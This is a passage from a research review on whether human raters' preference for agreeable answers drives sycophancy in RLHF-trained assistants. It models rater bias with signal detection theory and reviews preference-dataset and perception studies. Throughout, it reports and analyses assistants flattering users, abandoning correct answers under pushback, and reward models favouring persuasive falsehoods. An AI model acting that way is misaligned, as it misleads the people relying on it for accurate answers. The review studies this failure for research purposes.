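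Blank and colleagues found a larger effect in one of the same models. They asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly and then had a user object. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% afterwards. In their own test of pushback, Yang and colleagues found an increase of only about three points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two tests differ in more than one way, since Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and their simulated users went on to offer reasons and citations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* gives a reason for caution with any such test, because it reports that how often a model changes its answer depends both on how far the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer before, and that later training mostly changes the firmness.

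The increase that Blank and colleagues found came from a difference between the models that wrote the answers, not from examples of sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 preference pairs had a user correcting a fact, and none of these rewarded giving in. But the large model that wrote many of the chosen answers gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones, a difference that was not visible in any single pair. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on those pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

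An assistant can therefore become more sycophantic during preference training even if nobody preferred a pleasing answer. To show that raters' wishes caused this, researchers would have to measure b in the raters.

### What to expect if raters do favour pleasing answers

The theorems of Shapira and colleagues cover the steps from raters' choices to the trained model, and the signal detection model adds the step from a rater's d′ and b to her choices. Most of the predictions below combine the two and do not appear in their paper.

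Training should do the most harm on hard questions, because b is most likely to exceed d′ there. The table shows how a rater with b = 0.5 would judge mixed pairs of different difficulty.

| d′ | Correction wins without bias | Correction wins with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 86% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 43% |

The same rater would teach an assistant to correct obvious mistakes and to go along with subtle ones. Even a b of 0.3 would be enough to teach it to go along on questions where she can hardly tell the answers apart. The problem could also grow with repeated training. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, which lowered readers' d′. If the same happened to raters, a b that did no harm in the first round could exceed d′ in a later one.

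The preference should also raise the reward for correct answers that agree with the user. With d′ = 1 and b = 0.5, a correct answer that pleases the rater wins 86% of comparisons instead of 76%, and its lead in reward grows from 1.15 to 1.78. Training would then make the assistant more likely to agree with users who are right. This looks like an improvement, so a test that includes only such users would not reveal the bias.

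This extra credit can do harm even when b is smaller than d′. The example has so far assumed that the reward model can distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong. Suppose instead that it detects only whether an answer agrees with the user. If users are right 70% of the time and the rater has d′ = 1 and no bias, agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons, only because they are usually correct. The reward model then scores agreeing answers 0.42 higher, and training at β = 5 raises their share from 30% to 78%, including for users who are wrong. A b of 0.5 would raise the score gap to 0.88 and the share to 97%. A weak reward model can therefore produce sycophancy from unbiased ratings, and a modest preference for pleasing answers makes it worse.

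More data of the same kind should not help, because the theorems already assume unlimited comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reaches a similar conclusion about raters under emotional strain, but only as a hypothesis, without data on how strain affects their choices. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from affected raters, and each is δ more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the average rate of choosing that kind rises by f × δ, however many raters there are. If a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. At β = 5, that would raise a 30% share of pleasing wrong answers to 44%.

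Taking a majority vote of several raters on each pair could even increase errors. With d′ = 1 and b = 1.5, one rater chooses the pleasing wrong answer 64% of the time. If eleven such raters vote independently, the majority chooses it 83% of the time. With b = 0.5, the same vote would raise the correction's chances from 64% to 83%, so a majority vote helps only if d′ is larger than b.

Raters who don't share the wish for a pleasing answer would help counter the bias. If all raters have d′ = 1, but some have a bias of b = 1.5 and the rest have none, the pleasing wrong answer wins most comparisons only when the biased raters supply more than about 65% of the ratings. A company could easily exceed that proportion if it recruited all its raters from an assistant's enthusiastic users or from people who share a popular misconception.

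## Do real preference datasets favour pleasing answers?

Researchers suspected early on that human ratings teach assistants to flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this in the ratings themselves, and much of the later work starts from that evidence. The study took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers play the user, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. A regression on these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

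Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted choices better. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points when the others stayed the same. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a desirability weight, b, of about 0.2, close to the rough figure from the picture experiments.

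The regression cannot show that raters wanted a false answer to be true, because its measure of agreement includes preferences as well as beliefs. A cook who asks for a vegetarian recipe, for example, is right to prefer an answer that gives her one. The regression also relies on GPT-4's judgments of which answers were truthful. If GPT-4 and the raters noticed different errors, the estimated effect of agreement could be too high or too low.

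### Corrections against well-written falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that bulls hate the colour red. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers told a language model to write a deceptive paragraph in support of the claim, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this paragraph with a one-sentence correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", and with a paragraph-long correction that explained the mistake.

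The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false paragraph above the one-sentence correction 95% of the time. Because the paragraph was polished and the correction had no explanation, this result is weak evidence about whether the model favours agreement. Corrections with explanations usually beat the false paragraph, which came close to winning half the time only on the hardest group of misconceptions, at 45%.

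Five crowdworkers then compared the false paragraph with the explained correction for each misconception, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. This fits the prediction that pleasing wrong answers do best where raters can hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. However, these crowdworkers had not written the prompts and did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, so they had little reason to hope the false paragraph was true. Low sensitivity (d′) and persuasive writing could explain their mistakes even if they had no such hope.

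The measure of difficulty has problems too. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 was to call them true, as a stand-in for how likely a person was to believe them. They also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be correct. The hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, so a rater who sided with the user on that claim had not clearly made a mistake.

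Even a modest weakness in the reward model affected which answers it selected. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to mislead. The answer it picked was sycophantic for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one. So for roughly half of them, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

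The effects of training on such scores were mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes more often. When the same reward model was used to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat mistakes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences probably cause part of the sycophancy in assistants, which is a fair reading. Their models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

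### Three datasets under one measure

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreeable answers may be a preference for correct ones. To separate the two, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from a team at Meta, used an AI grader to judge both the user's claim and the answers. The grader sorted claims into seven groups, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable, and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was sycophantic matched human judgments on about 92% of a test set.

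The team applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer collection in which people from five countries chose among four answers. They split each four-way choice into pairs. Across the three datasets, they kept only the 41,783 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. Their main measure, the agreeability gap, is how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

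| | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

The Meta team describes the gaps as weak, and they are small as a share of all pairs. But a reward model cannot learn to favour or avoid agreement from a pair of equally agreeable answers, so the last column, calculated from the team's figures, leaves those pairs out. There, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are almost identical, and in both the more agreeable answer wins clearly more than half the time.

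The gaps were also positive in all three datasets with two other AI graders, and Community Alignment's was again the smallest. However, any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was. If the graders' mistakes are unrelated to the raters' choices, they shrink the measured gap, and the real preference is somewhat stronger.

### When the user is wrong

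Raters who cared only about correctness would favour answers that agree with valid claims and disagree with invalid ones. The table shows the gap for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or about other people | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
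| Invalid, moral or about other people | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, raters favoured the more agreeable answer when the claim was valid, as they should. When a moral claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Meta team concludes that the data do not support a general preference for flattery, and that the pressure to agree arises only with particular combinations of claims, users and instructions.

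That conclusion is reasonable for the averages, but some of these groups may be small. The researchers say only that each contained more than 100 comparisons. In a group of 100, chance alone could move a gap by about 13 points either way. The Chatbot Arena figure would still be clearly positive, but the Community Alignment figure could easily be zero.

Community Alignment's American raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and by 3.4 points on valid ones. Most of this difference comes from ties, which were much more common for valid claims. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 60% of the time on invalid claims and 59% on valid ones, so these raters' preference for agreement barely depended on whether the user was right. On contested claims that users made about themselves, the same raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points.

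Raters also favoured agreement more strongly when users were defensive or seemed to want validation. When these users made valid claims, the gap was 21.8 points in Chatbot Arena and 19.3 in HH-RLHF. When users invited criticism and made invalid claims, the gap was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena but still +6.7 in HH-RLHF.

### What the figures imply about the desirability weight

The agreeability scale can obscure errors, which matter most for training, because one answer may be more agreeable than another without either being wrong. The Meta team therefore also flagged an answer as an outright error if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting or strongly challenged a valid one.

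These flags can be used to estimate b and d′, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* does not do. By the earlier formulas for paired comparisons, the agreeing answer should win with probability Φ((b + d′)/√2) when the user is right and Φ((b − d′)/√2) when the user is wrong, so the two win rates are enough to solve for b and d′. The table uses only pairs in which exactly one answer made the error in question.

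| | Agreeing answer wins when the user is right | Agreeing answer wins when the user is wrong | Implied b | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Community Alignment | 61% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, b is larger than d′, so training on either dataset should make an assistant more sycophantic. In pairs where only one answer wrongly agreed, that answer won 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 58% in HH-RLHF. Each dataset has over 2,500 such pairs, so these win rates are unlikely to be due to chance. If a reward model learned exactly these preferences, training at β = 5 would raise the share of wrongly agreeing answers from 30% to about 56% with Chatbot Arena and 68% with HH-RLHF. With Community Alignment, the share would hardly change.

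All of this is inferred from summary figures, and b covers anything that makes agreeing answers more attractive, including a warmer tone or better writing. The pairs in the two columns also involve different claims. The very low d′ for HH-RLHF probably reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the raters', since random mistakes in the flags shrink both estimates. The Meta team did not train a model on the data, so nobody knows whether training would have the predicted effect.

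With those reservations, the results look more like a moderate preference for agreement than like people simply choosing the correct answer. In HH-RLHF, chosen answers wrongly agreed with the user more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points across all pairs. Even such a small average difference can still matter, because it favours wrong agreement and training can amplify it.

### Rating an assistant that takes your side

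Preference datasets rarely record what a rater hoped to hear, but experiments can give people a personal stake and then randomly assign the answer they receive. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

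In an earlier version covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the supportive answers about 9% higher in quality. The difference on a seven-point scale was 0.64 points for the imagined disputes and 0.46 for the real ones. People also trusted the supportive assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as people who had talked to the critical one did.

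The experiment with imagined disputes is more informative about the effect of agreement itself, because GPT-4o wrote both replies in the same style, so better writing is less likely to explain the difference. In the live chats, the researchers told the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Anyone might dislike talking to such an assistant, even if they didn't particularly want to hear that they were right.

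The higher ratings may be due to a wish to be in the right, but participants may also have rated the supportive replies highly because they found them convincing. The supportive replies did persuade people, who judged themselves to be more in the right after receiving them, by about two points on the seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and one point for the real ones. The verdict went against the user in every imagined dispute, so support was never correct in those cases, and the ratings cannot be used to calculate d′ or c.

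Political conversations gave a similar result. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report that 3,285 people in three experiments consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged their beliefs. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The researchers also found that a one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. That enjoyment could act as a small reward for saying yes, which can lower a rater's threshold.

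Both teams compared agreement with opposition, so a preference for the agreeable assistant could come from liking agreement, disliking criticism or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) raises this problem and adds an assistant that presents several perspectives without taking sides.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a model. One was the ordinary model with no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement and was told to stay respectful, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one randomly assigned version. In a separate test, simulated users repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary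 one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on standard tests, so more flattery may have added little.

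Naveed and Fain point out that they did not control warmth and tone separately from agreement. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so participants never had to choose between a pleasing falsehood and an unwelcome truth. The study shows that a much more reliable assistant can still get lower ratings, but it can't show that people would accept false answers to avoid disagreement.

People can notice sycophancy when researchers ask them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots built to be less sycophantic. But recognising that an assistant agrees too readily is easier than knowing whether it is wrong, so a user who notices sycophancy may still have a low d′ for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

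The thumbs-up clicks that fed into the withdrawn GPT-4o update came from users who cared what the answers said. Users rate one answer at a time, so a lenient threshold can directly affect each click. They also choose whether to click, and pleased users may click more often. OpenAI's account does not separate the clicks' effect from that of its other changes, so the episode makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how large its effect was.

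### Other reasons for choosing the agreeing answer

Several explanations predict the same choices. The table gives the agreeing answer's win rate for different raters under the paired-comparison model.

| Rater | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject fairly well, no wish (d′ = 1, b = 0) | 76% | 24% |
| Cannot tell the answers apart, no wish (d′ = 0, b = 0) | 50% | 50% |
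| Cannot tell them apart but wants the user to be right (b = 0.5) | 64% | 64% |
| Has no wish but shares the user's belief, which adds 0.5 to the agreeing answer | 64% | 64% |
| Has no wish or belief, but the agreeing answer is better written, which adds 0.5 | 64% | 64% |

Ignorance alone can raise the agreeing answer's share of choices to 50%, but no higher. It could explain why Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did worse on hard misconceptions, and why choices in Community Alignment split evenly when the user was wrong. The 55% and 58% in the other two datasets must have another cause as well, even if ignorance makes it easier for that cause to decide the outcome.

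A shared misconception is harder to rule out. In Chatbot Arena, someone who states a false belief and then votes usually still holds it when she reads the answers. Choosing the agreeing answer because she thinks it is correct looks exactly like choosing it because she wants it to be correct, as the third and fourth rows show. The two reasons are especially hard to tell apart for moral claims, because a person who thinks she behaved well usually also wants to have behaved well.

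Persuasive writing is a serious alternative explanation for a preference for pleasing answers when different models wrote the two answers, as they usually did in Chatbot Arena. A stronger model may be both more fluent and more agreeable, and voters could choose its answer for its fluency. Blank and colleagues found something similar in AI-generated pairs, where a model could learn sycophancy from a large model's answers although no single pair showed it. Style probably explains less of Cheng and colleagues' result with imagined disputes, because the two replies matched in style.

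Instructions can also lead raters to favour agreement. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. A conscientious worker might conclude that such a user would prefer support, and choose the supportive answer even though she knew it was wrong. She could be good at telling right answers from wrong ones (a high d′) and have no wish of her own for a pleasing answer. The task would have changed the payoffs, making it sensible for her to accept the agreeing answer more readily.

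The Meta team suggests that the protocols put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer she personally likes, while Community Alignment encourages raters to think about values. This could explain why Community Alignment shows so little preference for agreement, but its raters also saw different questions and answers.

These studies are good evidence that people often favour agreeable answers, and the Meta figures suggest that this preference sometimes outweighs correctness. The evidence that wanting something to be true causes the preference is much weaker. None of these studies randomly assigned what raters wanted to be true, and none reports d′ and c for raters' judgments of AI answers. The causal evidence comes mainly from the experiments with pictures and factories, which randomly assigned what people hoped for.

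### Does it matter who wrote the question?

If raters' wishes do affect their ratings, the preference for agreement should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they have the most at stake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these raters are more likely to share the misconception in the prompt, and Sharma and colleagues expected their independent crowdworkers to give more reliable feedback than users would.

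Some of the Meta results fit this conjecture. Chatbot Arena, where real users rate answers to their own questions, has the largest implied b and by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. As the possible harm from a wrong response rose from low to high, the agreeability gap also grew in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9. This may be because a real user has something to lose when the stakes are high, while a crowdworker playing a part does not and may become more careful.

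Other results point the opposite way. When only one of the two answers wrongly agreed with the user, people chose it slightly more often in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. When users were wrong but had invited criticism, only the Chatbot Arena voters favoured the less agreeable answer.

Comparing the three datasets cannot show whether who rates the answers affects how often agreement wins, because the datasets differ in other ways that could affect it too. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem closed to criticism. HH-RLHF has more valid claims than Chatbot Arena, and factual claims appear in 92% of its conversations, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Community Alignment offers four answers instead of two and draws its raters from several countries. HH-RLHF also blurs the distinction between users and other raters, because its crowdworkers took the user's point of view.

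Cheng and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison from outside these datasets. People who only imagined being in a dispute favoured the supportive reply by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.97), and people discussing their own conflicts favoured it by 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66). The intervals overlap, and the experiments differed in many other ways, including whether participants read a single reply or had a conversation, but there is no sign that a real stake made the preference stronger. Asking outsiders to imagine themselves in the user's place may be enough to produce much of the same preference. If so, hiring separate raters would help only if they also judged the answers from their own point of view.

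## What has corrected a misplaced threshold in perception experiments?

If raters accept pleasing answers too readily, those collecting the ratings might try to move the acceptance threshold back. Perception researchers have tried several ways to do this in tasks where people detect a faint signal, recognise a face or sort pictures into categories. Their participants were mostly students, and none judged AI answers. The biases came mainly from payoffs or from how often something appeared (its base rate).

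### Shifts that stop short

People tend to shift their criterion too little when payoffs favour one answer, as Landy reported, and also when they know one answer is correct more often. *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) measured this in two groups of 39 people, who each completed ten sessions within six weeks. In each session, participants saw a series of faces for 0.3 seconds each, then a longer series in which they said whether each face was old (one they had just seen) or new.

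The first group earned 5 cents for each right answer. In some blocks they lost 10 cents for calling an old face new, so it made sense to say "old" readily. In others they lost 10 cents for calling a new face old. The second group earned a flat $10 per session, but knew that 75% of the faces were old in some blocks and 25% in others. For both groups, the formula for the best criterion says that the criteria in the two kinds of block should be 2 × ln 3 / d′ apart, or about 2.2 / d′.

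| | d′ | Average shift in c | Best shift in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, faces studied once | 0.41 | 2.03 | 5.4 |
| Payoffs, faces studied five times | 0.87 | 1.98 | 2.5 |
| Base rates, faces studied once | 0.27 | 1.20 | 8.1 |
| Base rates, faces studied five times | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.6 |

Participants shifted about as far when the faces were hard to recognise as when they were easier. They should have shifted much further for the hard faces, because weak evidence should count for less. The payoff group came closer to the best shift, but it was also the only group whose pay depended on performance, so its members may simply have been more motivated.

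### Why people stop short

One explanation is that people underestimate how uneven the base rates are. Someone who knows that 75% of the faces are old but acts as if the figure were 65% would shift only 56% as far as she should. That is close to what the base-rate group did with the easier faces. Underestimation cannot explain why the payoff group also fell short, since half of its faces were old in every block.

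People might also match their answers to the base rate, saying "old" 70% of the time when 70% of the items are old. A person who cannot tell old from new would then be right 58% of the time, but always saying "old" would make her right 70% of the time. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) asked 112 students to recognise computer-generated people who looked so alike that the students could barely tell old from new (d′ averaged 0.13). In blocks where 70% were old, a student with the average criterion and no feedback would say "old" about 65% of the time and be right about 59% of the time.

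This looks like matching, but Layher and colleagues warn that the average can resemble matching even if few people do it, because some people give nearly the same answer throughout a block and others do not shift at all. Matching also predicts no shift when half the items are old and only the penalties change, but people do shift in that case.

A third explanation is the unsteady criterion that Zheng and colleagues described, since keeping a criterion shifted takes effort. But Kantner and colleagues doubt that it could waver enough to explain their results.

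Locke and Robinson add that people may overestimate their own ability. If a person's d′ is 0.5 but she believes it is 1, she will shift her criterion half as far as she should. She may also care more about being right than about earning the most. In some models of learning, people adjust their criterion gradually and stop once their earnings no longer seem to rise.

The last idea fits Layher and colleagues' payoffs well. With the easier faces, moving from a neutral criterion to the group's average of −0.98 in lenient blocks would earn about 97% of the extra money available from shifting, and few people would notice the remaining 3%. With the harder faces, a similar criterion would earn about 81%, so a person who stopped there would lose more.

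Kantner and colleagues favour another explanation, which Green and Swets proposed in the 1960s. It holds that people are reluctant to ignore evidence, even when it is nearly worthless. To test this, Kantner and colleagues had 91 students play a security guard who must recognise suspicious people. On one kind of patrol, the students would merely question anyone they called suspicious, so they had to avoid missing suspects. On the other, anyone they called suspicious would be hunted down and probably injured, so they had to avoid accusing the innocent.

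Each student did one version after studying the suspects and another without studying them, which the cover story blamed on an equipment failure. In the second version students had no memory to rely on, so their safest course was to give the same answer throughout each patrol. The researchers also warned them that clothing, skin colour and expression were no help in identifying suspects. Even so, students accused at least 24% of the innocent people on patrols where a false accusation was the serious mistake, and missed at least 32% of the suspects on patrols where a miss was the serious mistake. Some said afterwards that they had judged by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

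Removing the evidence helped some students. Sixteen eliminated at least one kind of serious mistake in the version without study, compared with two in the ordinary version. But the average improvement appeared mainly among those who had done the ordinary version first. They shifted their thresholds by 1.66 without study and 0.55 with it, while those who began without study shifted by 0.85 and 0.76. Students probably shifted too little partly because they were reluctant to ignore evidence, although some may have varied their answers because they thought a memory experiment required it.

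### Some people shift and others hardly do

People differed widely in how far they shifted their criterion, and these differences were stable across sessions. In Layher and colleagues' study, the size of a person's shift in one session correlated with its size in the next at a median of 0.75 in the payoff group and 0.83 in the base-rate group. Some people made large shifts in every session, while others hardly shifted even by the tenth, although shifting so little lost them money. How far people shifted was not consistently related to where they set their criterion when they had no reason to favor either answer.

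Layher and colleagues then tested whether personality, motivation or performance on other mental tasks could explain these differences, but none did. People who shifted too little could still set a very strict standard for reporting high confidence, so the researchers think these people are able to shift but unwilling to. That is plausible, though reserving a "very sure" rating for strong evidence is easier to accept than giving an answer that contradicts one's own memory.

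A procedure that works on average could therefore leave many raters' thresholds unchanged. Layher and colleagues studied deliberate shifts, so their results do not show whether someone whose threshold moves little in response to payoffs would also move it little when hoping for a pleasing answer.

### Payoffs and trial-by-trial feedback

Kantner and colleagues compared payoffs, base rates and instructions in a second experiment with 234 students, who each did two of the three tasks. In the payoff task, a right answer earned 10 cents and the more serious mistake cost 20 cents. The base-rate task again had 70% or 30% old items, and the patrol task used only the guard story. About half of the students learned after every answer whether it was right. The table combines the groups that did each task.

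| Reason to shift | Shift in c, no feedback | Shift in c, with feedback | Serious mistakes, no feedback | Serious mistakes, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 0.97 | 1.77 | 30% | 20% |
| Base rates | 0.86 | 1.69 | 33% | 21% |
| Patrol instructions | 0.78 | 1.12 | 34% | 29% |

Money alone worked no better than the other reasons for shifting the criterion. With d′ averaging only about 0.15, a student in a lenient payoff block could earn an average of 5 cents per item by always saying "old", but a little under 3 cents with the average criterion and no feedback. Feedback nearly doubled the shift in the payoff and base-rate tasks. Neither payoffs nor feedback had a significant effect on d′, so the improvement came from the criterion. The students who got feedback had it throughout, so the experiment could not show whether the effect would last once feedback stopped.

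Feedback can also move the criterion the wrong way. In the first experiment, only 30% of the people on each patrol were suspicious. On patrols where the students had to avoid missing suspects, average c was −0.46 without feedback and −0.19 with it, and students with feedback missed about ten percentage points more suspects. They had learned from the feedback that suspects were uncommon and adjusted to be right more often, against their instructions. When Kantner and colleagues raised the share of suspicious people to half in the second experiment, feedback reduced misses instead.

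Someone who rates AI answers and gets feedback after each rating could likewise learn to accept nearly everything if most of the answers are correct.

Feedback based on an ideal observer is meant to avoid this problem. An ideal observer is an imaginary judge who has the same evidence as the participant and always uses the best criterion. Suppose a student in a lenient payoff block follows the best policy, which is to say "old" every time. From ordinary feedback, she learns that she is wrong half the time, which may tempt her to abandon the policy. From ideal-observer feedback, she would learn that "old" was the best answer every time.

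Bohil and Maddox tried this method in categorization tasks where unequal payoffs had produced the bias. It brought participants closer to the best criterion than ordinary feedback did. The experimenter has to know how strong the evidence was on each trial, which is easy when she designed the pictures but much harder with written answers.

### Retraining people who miss rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

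People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they adopt a stricter criterion for saying that a target is present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare. The effect on sensitivity (d′) was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so 1.8 may be an overestimate.

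The shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people come to expect no target. The stricter criterion makes them more accurate overall, but a screener's employer cares far more about a missed weapon than about an unnecessary search.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing these misses, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was inserting short blocks with frequent targets and feedback between longer blocks with rare targets and no feedback. People seem to have estimated how common targets were from the blocks with feedback and applied that estimate to the others.

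Caruso and colleagues report that the criterion became more lenient and stayed that way into the later blocks. Detections and false alarms both rose, while d′ did not improve. The shift might be worthwhile for a baggage screener, but each extra detection comes with additional false alarms, which can be numerous when nearly every bag is harmless.

In a much larger experiment, *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people used an online app to label pictures of skin marks as melanoma or harmless moles. Each block had 80 pictures, either 50% or 20% of them melanoma, with full feedback or none. With feedback, people used a stricter criterion for melanoma when it was less common, and missed more cases. *Just published*, a post by Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, reports that the effects of a block with feedback could last for days and appear when a person returned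 to a similar task. This is the best sign so far that a corrected threshold can persist after the feedback ends. It also means an unrepresentative practice block could leave people with the wrong threshold for some time.

Researchers have also shifted the criterion with false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses, which made them more willing to report a target. In a mammogram task, exaggerated reports of misses at the end of each block overcorrected and made people too lenient. Both methods countered one bias by giving people a false belief.

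Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people sorted pictures one at a time and began to include more borderline cases in a category as it became less common. Raters who get no feedback might likewise call more borderline AI answers wrong as assistants improve, but none of these experiments tested this.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) scattered trials with known targets and feedback among the ordinary ones, instead of grouping them in a block. People missed fewer rare targets, but their criterion did not change. Eye tracking suggested that they had become better at directing their search towards features of the targets they saw most often in the added trials. The benefit depended on how often a particular target appeared in those trials, so practice with one kind of target may not help much with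 others.

A second reader may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone, although searching in pairs did not improve detection in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment.

### Making the picture noisier

A small amount of random noise can make a faint picture easier to see, because the flicker sometimes makes parts of it bright enough to notice. Rowe and van Boxtel (2025), in *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, tested whether noise also reduces bias. They showed 22 people dim letters, either consonants or vowels, and told them that one kind would appear 80% of the time. They excluded six other people who showed no bias towards the frequent kind.

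In the table, a positive c means that people were reluctant to report the rare kind of letter. The last column gives the criterion that would maximize accuracy for a person with that d′, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Noise level | d′ | c | Best c for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 2.30 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

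Moderate noise more than doubled d′ and reduced c by about 0.2. People correctly reported 73% of rare letters at a noise level of 0.76, up from 47% without noise, and they also got better at the frequent ones. But calling the reduction in c a correction is misleading, at least if the aim is accuracy, because with 80% of the letters of one kind and a d′ of 1, people should have leaned towards that kind more than they originally did.

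The smaller bias could be a sensible response to clearer letters, since someone who can see a letter has less need to guess from the base rate. Rowe and van Boxtel argue that the criterion moved independently, because the weakest noise reduced c without significantly raising accuracy. But d′ rose significantly at that noise level, from 1.0 to 1.6. They also found only weak evidence of a correlation between accuracy and the criterion, which does not show that they are unrelated.

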